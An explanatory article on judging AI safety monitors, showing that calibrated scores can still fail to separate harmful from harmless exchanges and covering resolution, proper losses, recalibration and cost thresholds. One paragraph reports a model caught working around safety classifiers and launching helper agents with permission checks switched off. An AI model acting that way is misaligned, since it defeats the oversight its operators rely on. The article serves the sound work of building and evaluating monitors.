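# Calibrated but uninformative AI safety monitors

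## What does a safety monitor's score say, and how can a calibrated score be useless?

A safety monitor scores each exchange with an AI model for the chance of harm, based on what the user asks or what the model does. Companies that run large language models use monitors because users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the models' safety training. When the score reaches a threshold chosen by the operator, the system may withhold the answer, or a person may read the conversation.

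An operator can treat a monitor's score as a probability only if it matches how often exchanges turn out to be harmful. For example, about 5% of the exchanges that score 5% should be harmful. Statisticians call such a score calibrated. Calibration is a sensible requirement, but a perfectly calibrated monitor can still give its operator no help in telling harmful exchanges from harmless ones, so calibration doesn't prove that the monitor works.

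### What monitors look at, and what follows from a flag

Many monitors are guard models, which are language models or text classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known family. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, distinguish prompt classification, where the guard model gets only the user's request, from response classification, where it also gets the answer and so can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question.

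A guard model of this type writes its verdict as a word, so the probability has to come from one step earlier. Before a language model produces a word it computes a number, called a logit, for every word or word fragment it could produce next. Liu and colleagues take the logits $z$ of the two label words and rescale them so that the results add up to one:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

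For example, logits of 2 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe" give a score of 88%. The formula converts any two logits into a number between 0% and 100%, but it doesn't guarantee that 88% of exchanges with that score are harmful.

An operator can also skip the special training and prompt a general language model to judge content against a written policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model for this kind of work, classifies content by reasoning from the policy it receives. But OpenAI reports in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better.

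A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model's layers compute as it processes text. Often a probe just multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and squashes the sum into a value between 0 and 1. The monitored model has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe needs very little extra computation.

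Monitors can usefully score more than conversations between users and chatbots. Anthropic also monitors how its models behave when its own staff use them, and it caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and, very rarely, launching helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. The harms that monitors look for are normally this rare.

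The mildest response to a flag is to log the exchange for later study, and the most serious is to notify the police. Refusal is more intrusive than logging. The monitor in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* checks the text and images that go into the image generator, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it, and the system blocks the request or the picture if either check finds a violation. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a softer response than refusal. When a biology classifier fires, the system passes the request from Fable 5 to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. Operators can also send flagged conversations to human reviewers or suspend the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* commits the company to notifying law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

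### Thresholds and the errors they produce

The operating threshold is the level at which a score triggers an action. An operator should set it according to how bad a missed harm is compared with a false alarm, but any threshold will leave mistakes among both the flagged and the unflagged exchanges.

Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful. When harm is rare, a monitor can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision, because the two have different denominators. People often confuse them because both concern false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 exchanges are harmful, so the base rate, meaning the share of all exchanges that are harmful, is 1%. A monitor with a false positive rate of 1% flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless exchanges.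 Even if it also flags all 100 harmful ones, only about half of its flags are correct.

Lowering a threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, or at best leaves one of them unchanged. An operator who wants fewer false alarms without more misses therefore needs better scores. With Anthropic's biology classifiers, both the threshold and the scores may have changed. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would shut out many harmless ones. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules behind the classifier's training data, retrained the classifier, and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says that the boundary moved and that the classifier got better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, which could serve a good or a bad purpose. Separating these two effects requires knowing how recall changed as well as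 how many fallbacks there were, because a higher threshold on the old scores would also have reduced fallbacks.

Researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to judge a monitor's scores without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every harmful exchange scores above every harmless one. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing a calibrated monitor's scores by ten would ruin their calibration without changing the AUROC.

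### How to check calibration

In symbols, a monitor is calibrated if, for every score $s$ that it gives,

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

A single exchange can't confirm or refute this, because a score of 30% is compatible with the exchange turning out either harmful or harmless. The check requires groups of exchanges. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the procedure with a table of 123 rain forecasts that Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920. Hallenbeck sorted the forecasts into ten bins by the stated chance of rain and counted the wet days in each. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40 to 49% bin, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little too low.

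A reliability diagram plots such a table, with the average score in each bin on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. The point for Hallenbeck's 40-to-49% bin is above it.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. With $N$ exchanges sorted into $M$ bins, and with $|B_m|$ for the number of exchanges in bin $m$,

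$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\bar{y}_m - \bar{s}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here $\bar{s}_m$ is the average score in the bin and $\bar{y}_m$ is the share of its exchanges that turned out harmful. The ECE is the average gap between score and observed frequency, weighted by bin size. It runs from 0 to 1, and a monitor that gives every harmless exchange 100% and every harmful one 0% gets 1, the worst value.

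Research on guard models often uses a related measure. Liu and colleagues take the model's confidence in whichever label it chose, safe or unsafe, and compare it with how often the label was right. They tested nine guard models, all from 2024 or earlier, on twelve datasets and found them overconfident. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. They reasonably recommend that developers publish calibration measurements when they release a guard model. But Silva Filho and colleagues point out that a classifier can get a perfect ECE of exactly 0 by ignoring its input and always outputting the base rate.

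### Three calibrated monitors

Suppose three monitors score the same 10,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Monitor A gives every exchange a score of 1%. Monitor B gives each exchange either 5% or 0.56%, and Monitor C gives each either 80% or 0.2%. The exchanges are divided among the scores as follows.

| Monitor | Score | Exchanges | Harmful | Observed harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
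| B, upper band | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| B, lower band | 0.56% | 9,000 | 50 | 0.56% |
| C, upper band | 80% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| C, lower band | 0.2% | 9,900 | 20 | 0.2% |

In every row the score equals the observed harm rate. (The lower scores of B and C are rounded from 50/9,000 and 20/9,900.) Every gap in the ECE formula is therefore zero, so all the monitors have an ECE of zero and calibration alone gives no basis for choosing between them.

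An operator using monitor B or C would naturally set the threshold at the upper score, flagging the upper band and passing the lower one. Monitor A gives everything the same score, so the operator can only flag everything or flag nothing.

| | A, flagging everything | B, flagging the upper band | C, flagging the upper band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmful ones among them | 100 | 50 | 80 |
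| Recall | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 9.6% | 0.2% |
| Precision | 1% | 5% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Monitor A gives every exchange the same 1% score, so it can't rank them. It reaches 100% recall only by flagging all 9,900 harmless exchanges as well. An operator who wanted to read only 1,000 conversations would have to draw them at random and would find about ten harmful ones. Someone could build A knowing only the base rate, without seeing any of the exchanges. Yet if its 1% score is read as a verdict of "safe" with 99% confidence, A is right 99% of the time, and its calibration error is also zero on the confidence version of the ECE.

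B is harder to judge. A reviewer who reads its upper band finds 50 harmful exchanges in 1,000, five times as many as in a random sample, but has to read nineteen harmless exchanges for each harmful one. That could be worthwhile for logging or a quick human look. B would be a very poor trigger for refusals, because it would block 950 harmless requests and still let half of the harm through. If an operator left the threshold at 50%, a common default for classifiers, B would never flag anything.

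C flags 100 exchanges, 80 of them correctly. It still misses 20, which may be too many if a single success would be catastrophic, but its flags justify actions that B's could not.

Because these monitors are calibrated, their operator can add up the scores to get the number of harmful exchanges. A's scores add up to 10,000 × 1%, or 100, which is the true number, and so do B's and C's. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) treats this as the whole point of calibration, which gives the number of events that will occur "without telling you which ones". A company could use monitor A to plan the size of its review team. But to refuse a request or suspend an account, it has to pick out particular exchanges, and A is no better for that than random selection.

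The usual reliability diagram can also hide the difference between A and B. With ten equal bins, both of B's scores fall into the lowest one, between 0 and 10%. The average score and the observed harm rate in that bin are both 1%, so B's diagram has a single point, in the same place as A's. When harm is rare, much of the difference between a useful monitor and a useless one can fall within a single bin.

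A monitor can also be badly calibrated but useful. Suppose one gives 40% to each of the 100 harmful exchanges and 20% to each of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its ECE is about 0.2, twenty times the base rate, yet a threshold at 40% catches all the harmful exchanges and raises no false alarms. Given some exchanges with known outcomes, its operator can quickly fix the calibration by replacing 40% with 100% and 20% with 0%. Relabelling can't make monitor A useful, because it gives 1% to every exchange, so harmful and harmless exchanges would still share the same score. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert make the same point about forecasts, writing that statistical correction can in principle always make a forecast reliable but cannot improve its ability to separate cases with different outcomes.

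### Where the distinction comes from

Weather forecasters faced these problems long before AI monitors existed. They issue probabilities every day and find out within hours whether the predicted weather occurred. By the middle of the twentieth century, they had been arguing about how to grade their forecasts for more than fifty years.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that forecasters could not game. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), adding the squares for "rain" and "no rain", and averaging over all forecasts. A perfect forecaster gets 0 and the worst possible one gets 2. In his example of ten real forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19. A forecaster who announced a 30% chance of rain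 every time would have scored 0.42. Those forecasts would have been perfectly calibrated, like monitor A's scores, but the gap between 0.19 and 0.42 shows how much worse they would have been.

Brier wrote that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities is "not sufficient to indicate how useful the forecasts ...". One must also know how often the forecaster uses each probability, and the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 1. But a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to back them gets a bad score. Brier attributed part of the early criticism from the Bureau's experimental forecasters to their disillusionment at how seldom they could forecast rain with much confidence.

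In 1963 the meteorologist Frederick Sanders showed that Brier's score is the sum of two quantities. One measures how well the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, and the other measures how well the forecaster has sorted the occasions into groups with different outcomes. Yates (1982), *External Correspondence*, gives the algebra. The two quantities fit the way some forecasters worked. Höltgen recounts that Sanders described a training in which forecasters first sorted similar weather situations into categories of likelihood and then attached a probability to each category. Calibration concerns the second step. Monitor A skips the first step, because it puts every exchange into the same category.

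Allan Murphy refined the split in 1973. How well a forecaster can sort depends partly on how predictable the local weather is, and Murphy separated this factor, which no forecaster controls, from the forecaster's own contribution. His version became standard, at least in psychology, where researchers had begun to study how well people judge their own uncertainty. They were slower to take up the lesson about usefulness. Yates surveyed their work in 1982 and complained that it stressed calibration, perhaps at the expense of more important things.

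In 1983 the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg asked how to compare forecasters who are all calibrated. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, describes the two extremes. The perfect forecaster predicts only 0 or 1 and is always right, while the "useless forecaster" repeats the probability that the listener already had. Both are perfectly calibrated. DeGroot and Fienberg ordered the forecasters between these extremes by refinement. One forecaster is at least as refined as another if adding random noise to the first one's predictions can reproduce the statistical behaviour of the second one's. Some pairs can't be ranked this way, but where a ranking exists, anyone choosing a single forecaster should prefer the more refined one, whatever decision depends on it. DeGroot also gave a rule of thumb that the best experts are those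 whose predictions are hardest to guess beforehand, and that there is little to gain from consulting one whose answer you already know. Monitor A offers little by this rule, because anyone who knows the base rate already knows what it will output for every exchange.

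## What are sharpness, resolution and refinement, and how are they measured?

DeGroot and Fienberg's ordering ranks monitor C above B and B above A, but it doesn't measure the gaps between them. To measure them, statisticians grade the monitors' scores with a loss function and split the average loss into one part due to poor calibration and another due to poor separation. This split works for a family of loss functions called proper losses.

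### Proper losses

A loss function $L(s, y)$ gives the penalty for a score $s$ once the outcome $y$ is known, with $y = 1$ for a harmful exchange and $y = 0$ for a harmless one. Suppose a monitor gives the same score $s$ to a group of exchanges, and a fraction $q$ of them are harmful. The average penalty in the group is

$$L(s,q) = q\,L(s,1) + (1-q)\,L(s,0)$$

A loss is proper if no score has a lower average penalty than $s = q$. It is strictly proper if every other score has a higher average penalty. Under a strictly proper loss, a monitor therefore minimizes its average penalty by reporting the true harm rate of each group.

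Some natural-looking losses fail this test. Suppose a developer penalises the absolute difference between score and outcome, and 5% of a group is harmful. Scoring the whole group at 5% gives an average loss of 0.095, while scoring it at 0% gives only 0.05, so the developer would be rewarding monitors for giving rare harms a score of zero.

Brier's squared gap, $(s-y)^2$, is strictly proper. A little algebra gives

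$$L(s,q) = (s-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $s = q$. A single square is enough here. Brier's original version counts both outcomes, which doubles every value, so it is worth checking which version an author used before comparing two published Brier scores.

The other common choice is log loss, also called cross-entropy, which developers often use to train classifiers. The penalty, in bits, is $-\log_2 s$ for a harmful exchange and $-\log_2(1-s)$ for a harmless one. Log loss is also strictly proper, but it has no upper limit, so a single harmful exchange scored at exactly 0% makes the average loss infinite.

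### Splitting the loss

We group exchanges that have the same score. We write $c$ for the share of harmful exchanges in a group and $\pi$ for the base rate.

In the group with score $s$ the average loss is $L(s,c)$. With the right score, $c$, it would have been $L(c,c)$. The difference between the two,

$$d(s,c) = L(s,c) - L(c,c)$$

is the price of miscalibration in that group, and it can't be negative if the loss is proper. Averaging over all groups gives the two-part split:

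$$\text{average loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(s,c)]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[L(c,c)]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

To split the refinement error further, compare the monitor with someone who knows only the base rate and gives every exchange the score $\pi$, as monitor A does. That person's loss in a group is $L(\pi,c)$. The formula for $L$ is linear in the harm rate, and the groups' harm rates average out to $\pi$, so the loss over all exchanges is $L(\pi,\pi)$. This is the uncertainty, which depends only on how common harm is. The refinement error is lower than the uncertainty by the average of $L(\pi,c) - L(c,c)$, or $d(\pi,c)$, and this amount is the resolution:

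$$\text{average loss} = \text{calibration error} + \underbrace{L(\pi,\pi)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(\pi,c)]}_{\text{resolution}}$$

Resolution can't be negative either. Under a strictly proper loss it is zero only when every group has the same harm rate.

Sanders and Murphy worked out these splits for the Brier score. DeGroot and Fienberg extended them to every proper loss with two outcomes, and Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended them to any finite number of outcomes. Bröcker thought that few atmospheric scientists knew of DeGroot and Fienberg's version.

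For the Brier score, the three-part split is

$$\mathbb{E}(s-y)^2 = \mathbb{E}(s-c)^2 + \pi(1-\pi) - \mathbb{E}(c-\pi)^2$$

so resolution is simply the variance of the harm rates across groups. For log loss, the uncertainty is the entropy of the outcome,

$$H(\pi) = -\pi\log_2\pi - (1-\pi)\log_2(1-\pi)$$

and resolution is the mutual information between score and outcome, as Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, point out. Mutual information is the average number of bits of uncertainty about the outcome that disappear when one learns the score.

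The calibration error in these formulas averages squared gaps, while the ECE averages absolute gaps, so subtracting an ECE from a Brier score doesn't give the refinement error.

The total loss by itself can make a useful monitor look worse than a useless one. The miscalibrated but useful monitor that gives 40% to every harmful exchange and 20% to every harmless one has a Brier score of 0.043, more than four times as bad as the useless monitor A's 0.0099. But its loss is all calibration error, while A's is all refinement error.

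### The three monitors in numbers

With a base rate of 1%, the Brier uncertainty is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. Monitor B gives a tenth of the exchanges 5%, which is 0.04 above the base rate, and the other nine tenths 0.56%, which is 0.0044 below it. Its resolution is

$$0.1 \times 0.04^2 + 0.9 \times 0.0044^2 \approx 0.00018$$

For C, the same sum is $0.01 \times 0.79^2 + 0.99 \times 0.008^2$, or about 0.0063. Nearly all of it comes from the 100 exchanges in the upper band. All three monitors are calibrated, so each one's average loss equals its refinement error.

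| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score: uncertainty | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Brier score: resolution | 0 | 0.00018 | 0.0063 |
| Brier score: average loss | 0.0099 | 0.0097 | 0.0036 |
| Share of uncertainty removed | 0% | 2% | 64% |
| Log loss: uncertainty (bits) | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Log loss: resolution (bits) | 0 | 0.0075 | 0.053 |
| Log loss: average loss (bits) | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.028 |
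| Share of uncertainty removed | 0% | 9% | 65% |

The raw losses are hard to interpret without a baseline. A's Brier score of 0.0099, on a scale from 0 to 1, is low only because harm is rare. A monitor that always predicted the base rate of harm would get the same score. The shares are more useful because they compare each monitor with that baseline.

C removes about the same share of the uncertainty under both losses, but B removes 2% under the Brier score and 9% under the other loss. The Brier score depends on differences in percentage points. For a calibrated monitor, the share of Brier uncertainty removed equals the average score of the harmful exchanges minus the average score of the harmless ones, because a calibrated score's covariance with the outcome equals its own variance. B gives harmful exchanges 2.8% on average and harmless ones 1.0%, a gap of 1.8 points. C's averages are 64.0%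 and 0.4%.

Log loss is much more sensitive to ratios than Brier loss is. Raising a group's score from 1% to 5% when 5% of the group is harmful lowers the group's average Brier loss by 0.0016. So does raising the score from 50% to 54% when 54% of the group is harmful. The first change lowers average log loss by about 0.060 bits, and the second by less than 0.005. Exchanges in B's upper band are harmful five times as often as the average exchange, which is real information about a rare event, but the difference in percentage points is small.

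The choice of loss can't change the order of A, B and C. An operator who had only C could imitate B by randomly flagging 60% of C's upper band and 9.5% of its lower band. This would give the same recall (50%) and false positive rate (9.6%) as B. Bröcker proves that a forecaster that can imitate another in this way has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper loss.

When neither monitor's scores can be reproduced from the other's, their ranking may depend on the loss function. Suppose a fourth monitor gives five of the 100 harmful exchanges a score of 100% and everything else 0.95%. It removes 5% of the uncertainty under the Brier score and 4% under log loss, so it beats B on the Brier score but loses to B on log loss. Which monitor an operator should prefer depends on what a flag triggers.

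### Three meanings of "sharpness"

Sharpness, in its narrowest sense, is how far the scores spread from the base rate towards 0 and 1, regardless of the outcomes. It is easy to make a monitor sharp. For example, a monitor that scores a random 1% of exchanges at 100% and the rest at 0% has the most extreme scores possible, but its resolution is zero because the harm rate is 1% in both groups. Its Brier score is 0.0198, twice A's.

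A calibrated monitor's scores equal the harm rates, so the spread of its scores is its resolution. This is probably why authors have used the same word for the spread and the resolution, and for a third quantity.

| What the author calls sharpness | How to recognise it | Clearer name |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the scores | Computing it needs no outcomes | Sharpness |
| Spread of the observed harm rates around the base rate | It is the subtracted term in the three-part split | Resolution |
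| The second part of the two-part split | The split has no separate uncertainty term | Refinement error, sometimes with its sign reversed |

Machine-learning papers mostly use "sharpness" to mean resolution. Popordanoska and colleagues do, as do Gruber and Buettner (2022) in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*. Bröcker calls the term resolution and mentions "sharpness" in a footnote, while *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) writes "resolution (or sharpness)". Masnadi-Shirazi (2013) uses both of the other meanings in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers*. He first describes refinement as the concentration of forecasts near 0 and 1, then defines it as the second part of the two-part split, and says meteorologists call it sharpness.

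Signs and constants vary too. Masnadi-Shirazi works with rewards, so higher refinement is better, unlike refinement error, which should be low. Popordanoska and colleagues omit a constant from their Brier refinement, so it equals the refinement error minus 1. With both outcomes counted, B would get −0.98 and C −0.99.

### Estimating resolution from bins

The calculation for A, B and C was easy because each monitor uses at most two scores. A real monitor might give 10,000 exchanges 10,000 different scores. Every group would then contain one exchange, with a harm rate of either 0 or 1, and by these formulas even a random-number generator would have perfect resolution. To avoid this, an estimator has to pool exchanges with similar scores.

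Binning, which the ECE also uses, is the oldest way to estimate resolution. The analyst calculates the variance of the bins' harm rates, weighting each bin by its size. The estimate depends heavily on how the bins are chosen. Ten bins of equal width put B's two scores in the same bin, so B's estimated resolution is zero. Ten bins of 1,000 exchanges each give the right estimate for B, because the top bin contains exactly the exchanges with B's higher score. For C, however, the same method puts the 100 high scores in the top bin with 900 low ones, and the estimated resolution is one-eleventh of the true value. Gruber and Buettner note that no default number of bins is best in every setting.

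Wide bins can only lower the estimated resolution, because they average over differences inside the bin. They also hide calibration errors, since scores that are too high and scores that are too low can cancel out.

Narrow bins cause the opposite problem. Suppose a monitor's scores are pure noise and an analyst sorts 10,000 exchanges into 100 bins of 100. The bins will average one harmful exchange each, but by chance some will contain none and others three. This scatter alone produces an apparent resolution of about 0.0001, more than half of B's real resolution. An analyst can estimate the scatter from the bin sizes and harm rates and subtract it, but that doesn't make the harm rates more precise.

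Rare harm makes this worse, because the precision of the estimate depends mostly on the number of harmful exchanges. In a labelled sample of 1,000 exchanges, B's upper band would contain about five harmful ones out of 100, and three or seven would be unsurprising. If the base rate is taken as 1%, the band's harm rate would be 2 points above the base rate with three harmful exchanges and 6 points above with seven. Resolution depends on the square of that difference, so the band's contribution would be nine times as large with seven as with three.

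### Estimating both terms by recalibration

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, offer another way to look at refinement error, which also leads to a better estimator. They prove that it is the lowest average loss that anyone can reach by relabelling the scores. If $f$ is the monitor and $g$ is any rule that replaces each score with another,

$$\text{refinement error}(f) = \min_{g}\ \text{loss}(g \circ f)$$

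A relabelling rule uses only the score, so it has to treat all exchanges with the same score alike. For a group with harm rate $c$, its best output is $c$, which leaves the loss $L(c,c)$. The average of these losses is the refinement error. The calibration error is how much the best relabelling lowers the loss. The uncertainty is the lowest loss a constant score can achieve, and resolution is the uncertainty minus the refinement error.

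An operator with labelled exchanges can turn this into a procedure:

1. Split the exchanges at random into two parts.
2. On one part, fit a recalibration map, meaning a rule that replaces scores so as to make the loss as low as possible.
3. On the other part, measure the average loss of the original scores, of the recalibrated scores, and of the base rate used as a constant score.
4. Take the loss after recalibration as the refinement error. The drop from the original loss is the calibration error, and the amount by which the recalibrated scores beat the constant is the resolution.

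Suppose the three losses are 0.120 bits for the original scores, 0.073 after recalibration and 0.081 for the constant. The original scores are worse than always predicting the base rate. The estimates are 0.047 bits for calibration error, 0.073 for refinement error and 0.008 for resolution, so despite its poorly calibrated scores, the monitor separates cases about as well as B.

Fitting the map and measuring the loss on separate parts of the data matters because a flexible map can fit chance patterns, which makes the refinement error look too low when the loss is measured on the same data. Berta and colleagues fit and measure on the same validation set, and they call their estimator biased. But they need it only to decide when to stop training a network, and they mostly use a map with a single adjustable number, which can't fit many chance patterns. With separate parts, the estimate of refinement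 error is on average somewhat too high, because the fitted map is never quite the best one. Overestimating the error is safer than underestimating it for an operator who wants to know whether a monitor is good enough.

### Choosing the recalibration map

The one-number map, temperature scaling, multiplies the log-odds of every score, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, by the same factor. A factor below 1 moves overconfident scores towards 50%, and a factor above 1 moves underconfident scores away from it. Berta and colleagues recommend temperature scaling for neural networks and prove that it is the best possible map in an idealised case where harmful and harmless inputs are equally common and follow two mirror-image bell curves.

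Safety monitors are far from that case because harm is rare. Temperature scaling leaves 50% at 50%, so it can't move a score from one side of 50% to the other. For the monitor that gives harmful exchanges 40% and harmless ones 20%, the best temperature leaves a Brier score of about 0.006, although the true refinement error is zero. Berta and colleagues note that unbalanced data require an extra constant added to the log-odds. With this constant, rescaling can move the 40% scores arbitrarily close to 100% and the 20% scores arbitrarily close to 0%, so the estimated refinement error approaches zero.

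Silva Filho and colleagues show that the logistic curve often used for recalibration suits underconfident scores but fits overconfident ones poorly, and that it miscalibrates scores that were already calibrated. The poor fit to overconfident scores is a drawback for guard models, which Liu and colleagues found to be overconfident. Beta calibration, which has three adjustable parameters, can correct both underconfident and overconfident scores and can leave calibrated scores unchanged. Temperature scaling with an added constant is a special case of beta calibration.

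Isotonic regression assumes only that the harm rate never falls as the score rises. It sorts the exchanges by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the rate does fall, until it no longer does. It can correct many more patterns than temperature scaling but is more likely to fit noise. When harm is rare, the lowest-scoring group often has a harm rate of exactly zero. A single harmful exchange in that group's score range in the data not used for fitting makes the log loss infinite. Using the Brier score or keeping the scores slightly above zero avoids this.

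The best recalibration map also depends on the loss. Popordanoska and colleagues recalibrated six image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a standard dataset of small images in 100 classes. Isotonic regression reduced the squared calibration error of all six but increased the log-loss calibration error of five by 12% to 26%. Temperature scaling reduced the log-loss calibration error of all six.

An operator who only wants to know whether recalibration helped can avoid most of these difficulties. Gruber and Buettner prove that recalibration leaves resolution unchanged if it never maps two different scores to the same value. Any change in the Brier score, which is easy to measure, is then a change in calibration error. In their experiments, the improvement estimated by most of the usual calibration estimators varied with the size of the test set, and with little data some estimates indicated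 that recalibration had made calibration worse.

### Kernel estimators

A kernel estimator replaces bins with a sliding average. To estimate the harm rate at a given score, it averages the outcomes of all the other exchanges, weighting those with nearby scores most heavily. The analyst then puts the estimated rates into the formula for refinement error. Popordanoska and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value as data accumulate, for every proper loss with a smooth formula. Its bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ exchanges, and its overall error in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In their tests on artificial data with a known calibration error, the kernel estimator was more accurate than binning.

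The method needs a lot of computing time because it compares every exchange with every other, which takes about 100 million comparisons for 10,000 exchanges and a trillion for a million. The researchers therefore suggest working with subsets. The analyst also has to choose how quickly the weights fall off with distance, which the researchers did partly by looking at the resulting curves. Weights that reach well beyond the gap between B's two scores would blur them together, much as a wide bin does.

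### What one score can hide

Resolution measures how well a monitor's scores separate cases, but it doesn't show whether a better monitor could separate them further. B's upper band contains 1,000 exchanges, 50 of them harmful. Perhaps those 50 are blatant requests for help with a crime, the other 950 are plainly innocent, and B can't tell them apart. Or perhaps all 1,000 are equally ambiguous, and each has a 5% chance of being harmful given everything in its text. The scores, outcomes and resolution are the same in both scenarios, but a better monitor could separate the harmful exchanges perfectly in the first and couldn't improve on B in the second.

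The avoidable part of the refinement error is called the grouping loss. Write $q$ for the probability that an exchange is harmful given everything the monitor can see. Then

$$\text{refinement error} = \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

Under the Brier score, the grouping loss is the variance of $q$ among exchanges with the same score, averaged over all scores. In B's upper band it is 0.0475 if the band mixes blatant and innocent requests, and zero if all the requests are equally ambiguous. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated test that assigns a 60% risk of cancer to everyone in a group. That is correct on average but wrong for each person, because half the group certainly has cancer and the other half has a 20% risk.

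The irreducible loss depends on the monitor's input. If a student and a would-be poisoner send identical questions about a toxin, no monitor given only the question can tell them apart, but one also given the earlier conversation might.

Masnadi-Shirazi goes further and argues that refinement depends only on the data a forecaster uses, not on the forecaster's skill. His argument assumes that different inputs always get different forecasts. The grouping loss is then zero, as Berta and colleagues also prove, because some rule could in principle identify each input from its score and look up the right probability. A monitor whose scores have enough decimal places might satisfy this assumption. But no operator can tell a blatant request from an innocent one by the tenth decimal of a score, so in practice grouping loss has to be measured over bands of similar scores.

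Measuring it is harder than measuring refinement error, because nobody knows $q$ for a single exchange. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound instead. They take the inputs whose scores fall in one band and train a small decision tree on half of them, using activations from the network's second-to-last layer, to find regions where the outcomes differ. They measure each region's outcome rate on the other half. If the rates differ by more than chance and the width of the band would explain, the band mixes cases that a better classifier could separate.

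Suppose such a tree split B's upper band into two equal halves with harm rates of 9% and 1%. Each half would be 4 points from the band's average, so the grouping loss in the band would be at least $0.04^2$, or 0.0016. The band holds a tenth of all exchanges, so it would add at least 0.00016 to the overall grouping loss. Using the split would therefore nearly double B's resolution, but finding it would take a lot of data. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest regions of about a dozen examples, which is reasonable when both outcomes are common, but a dozen exchanges from B's upper band would usually contain at most one harmful exchange.

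They applied the method to 15 existing image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. Most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss on a collection of images of paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. After isotonic regression, ConvNeXt Tiny was well calibrated on these images overall, but it was strongly overconfident on some kinds and underconfident on others. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on five topics it hadn't been trained on, but showed no sign of it on the five it had. Recalibration didn't change the grouping loss in either experiment. The findings of little or no grouping loss are weaker evidence than the positive findings, because a lower bound near zero can also mean that the tree failed to find the right split.

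## How informative must a score be before anyone can act on it?

Resolution measures a monitor's performance across all the exchanges it scores, but an operator has to decide about one exchange at a time. Whether a score of 5% justifies refusing a request depends on how bad refusing a harmless request would be compared with answering a harmful one.

### The cost rule

Let $F$ be the cost of a false alarm, meaning an action against a harmless exchange, and $M$ the cost of a miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. If a calibrated monitor gives an exchange the score $s$, acting on it costs $(1-s)F$ on average and leaving it alone costs $sM$. Acting is cheaper when $sM$ is larger than $(1-s)F$, which happens when

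$$s > t, \qquad t = \frac{F}{F+M}$$

The threshold $t$ depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, $t$ is 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad, $t$ is 1/11, or 9.1%. In Höltgen's everyday example, getting caught in the rain without an umbrella is three times as bad as carrying one on a dry day, so it is worth taking the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 25%.

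Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that no other threshold does better for a calibrated model. They use a version of the 1922 rule in which acting has a cost even when it is right, so the threshold is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting prevents. This version suits human review because a reviewer's time costs the same whether or not the conversation is harmful.

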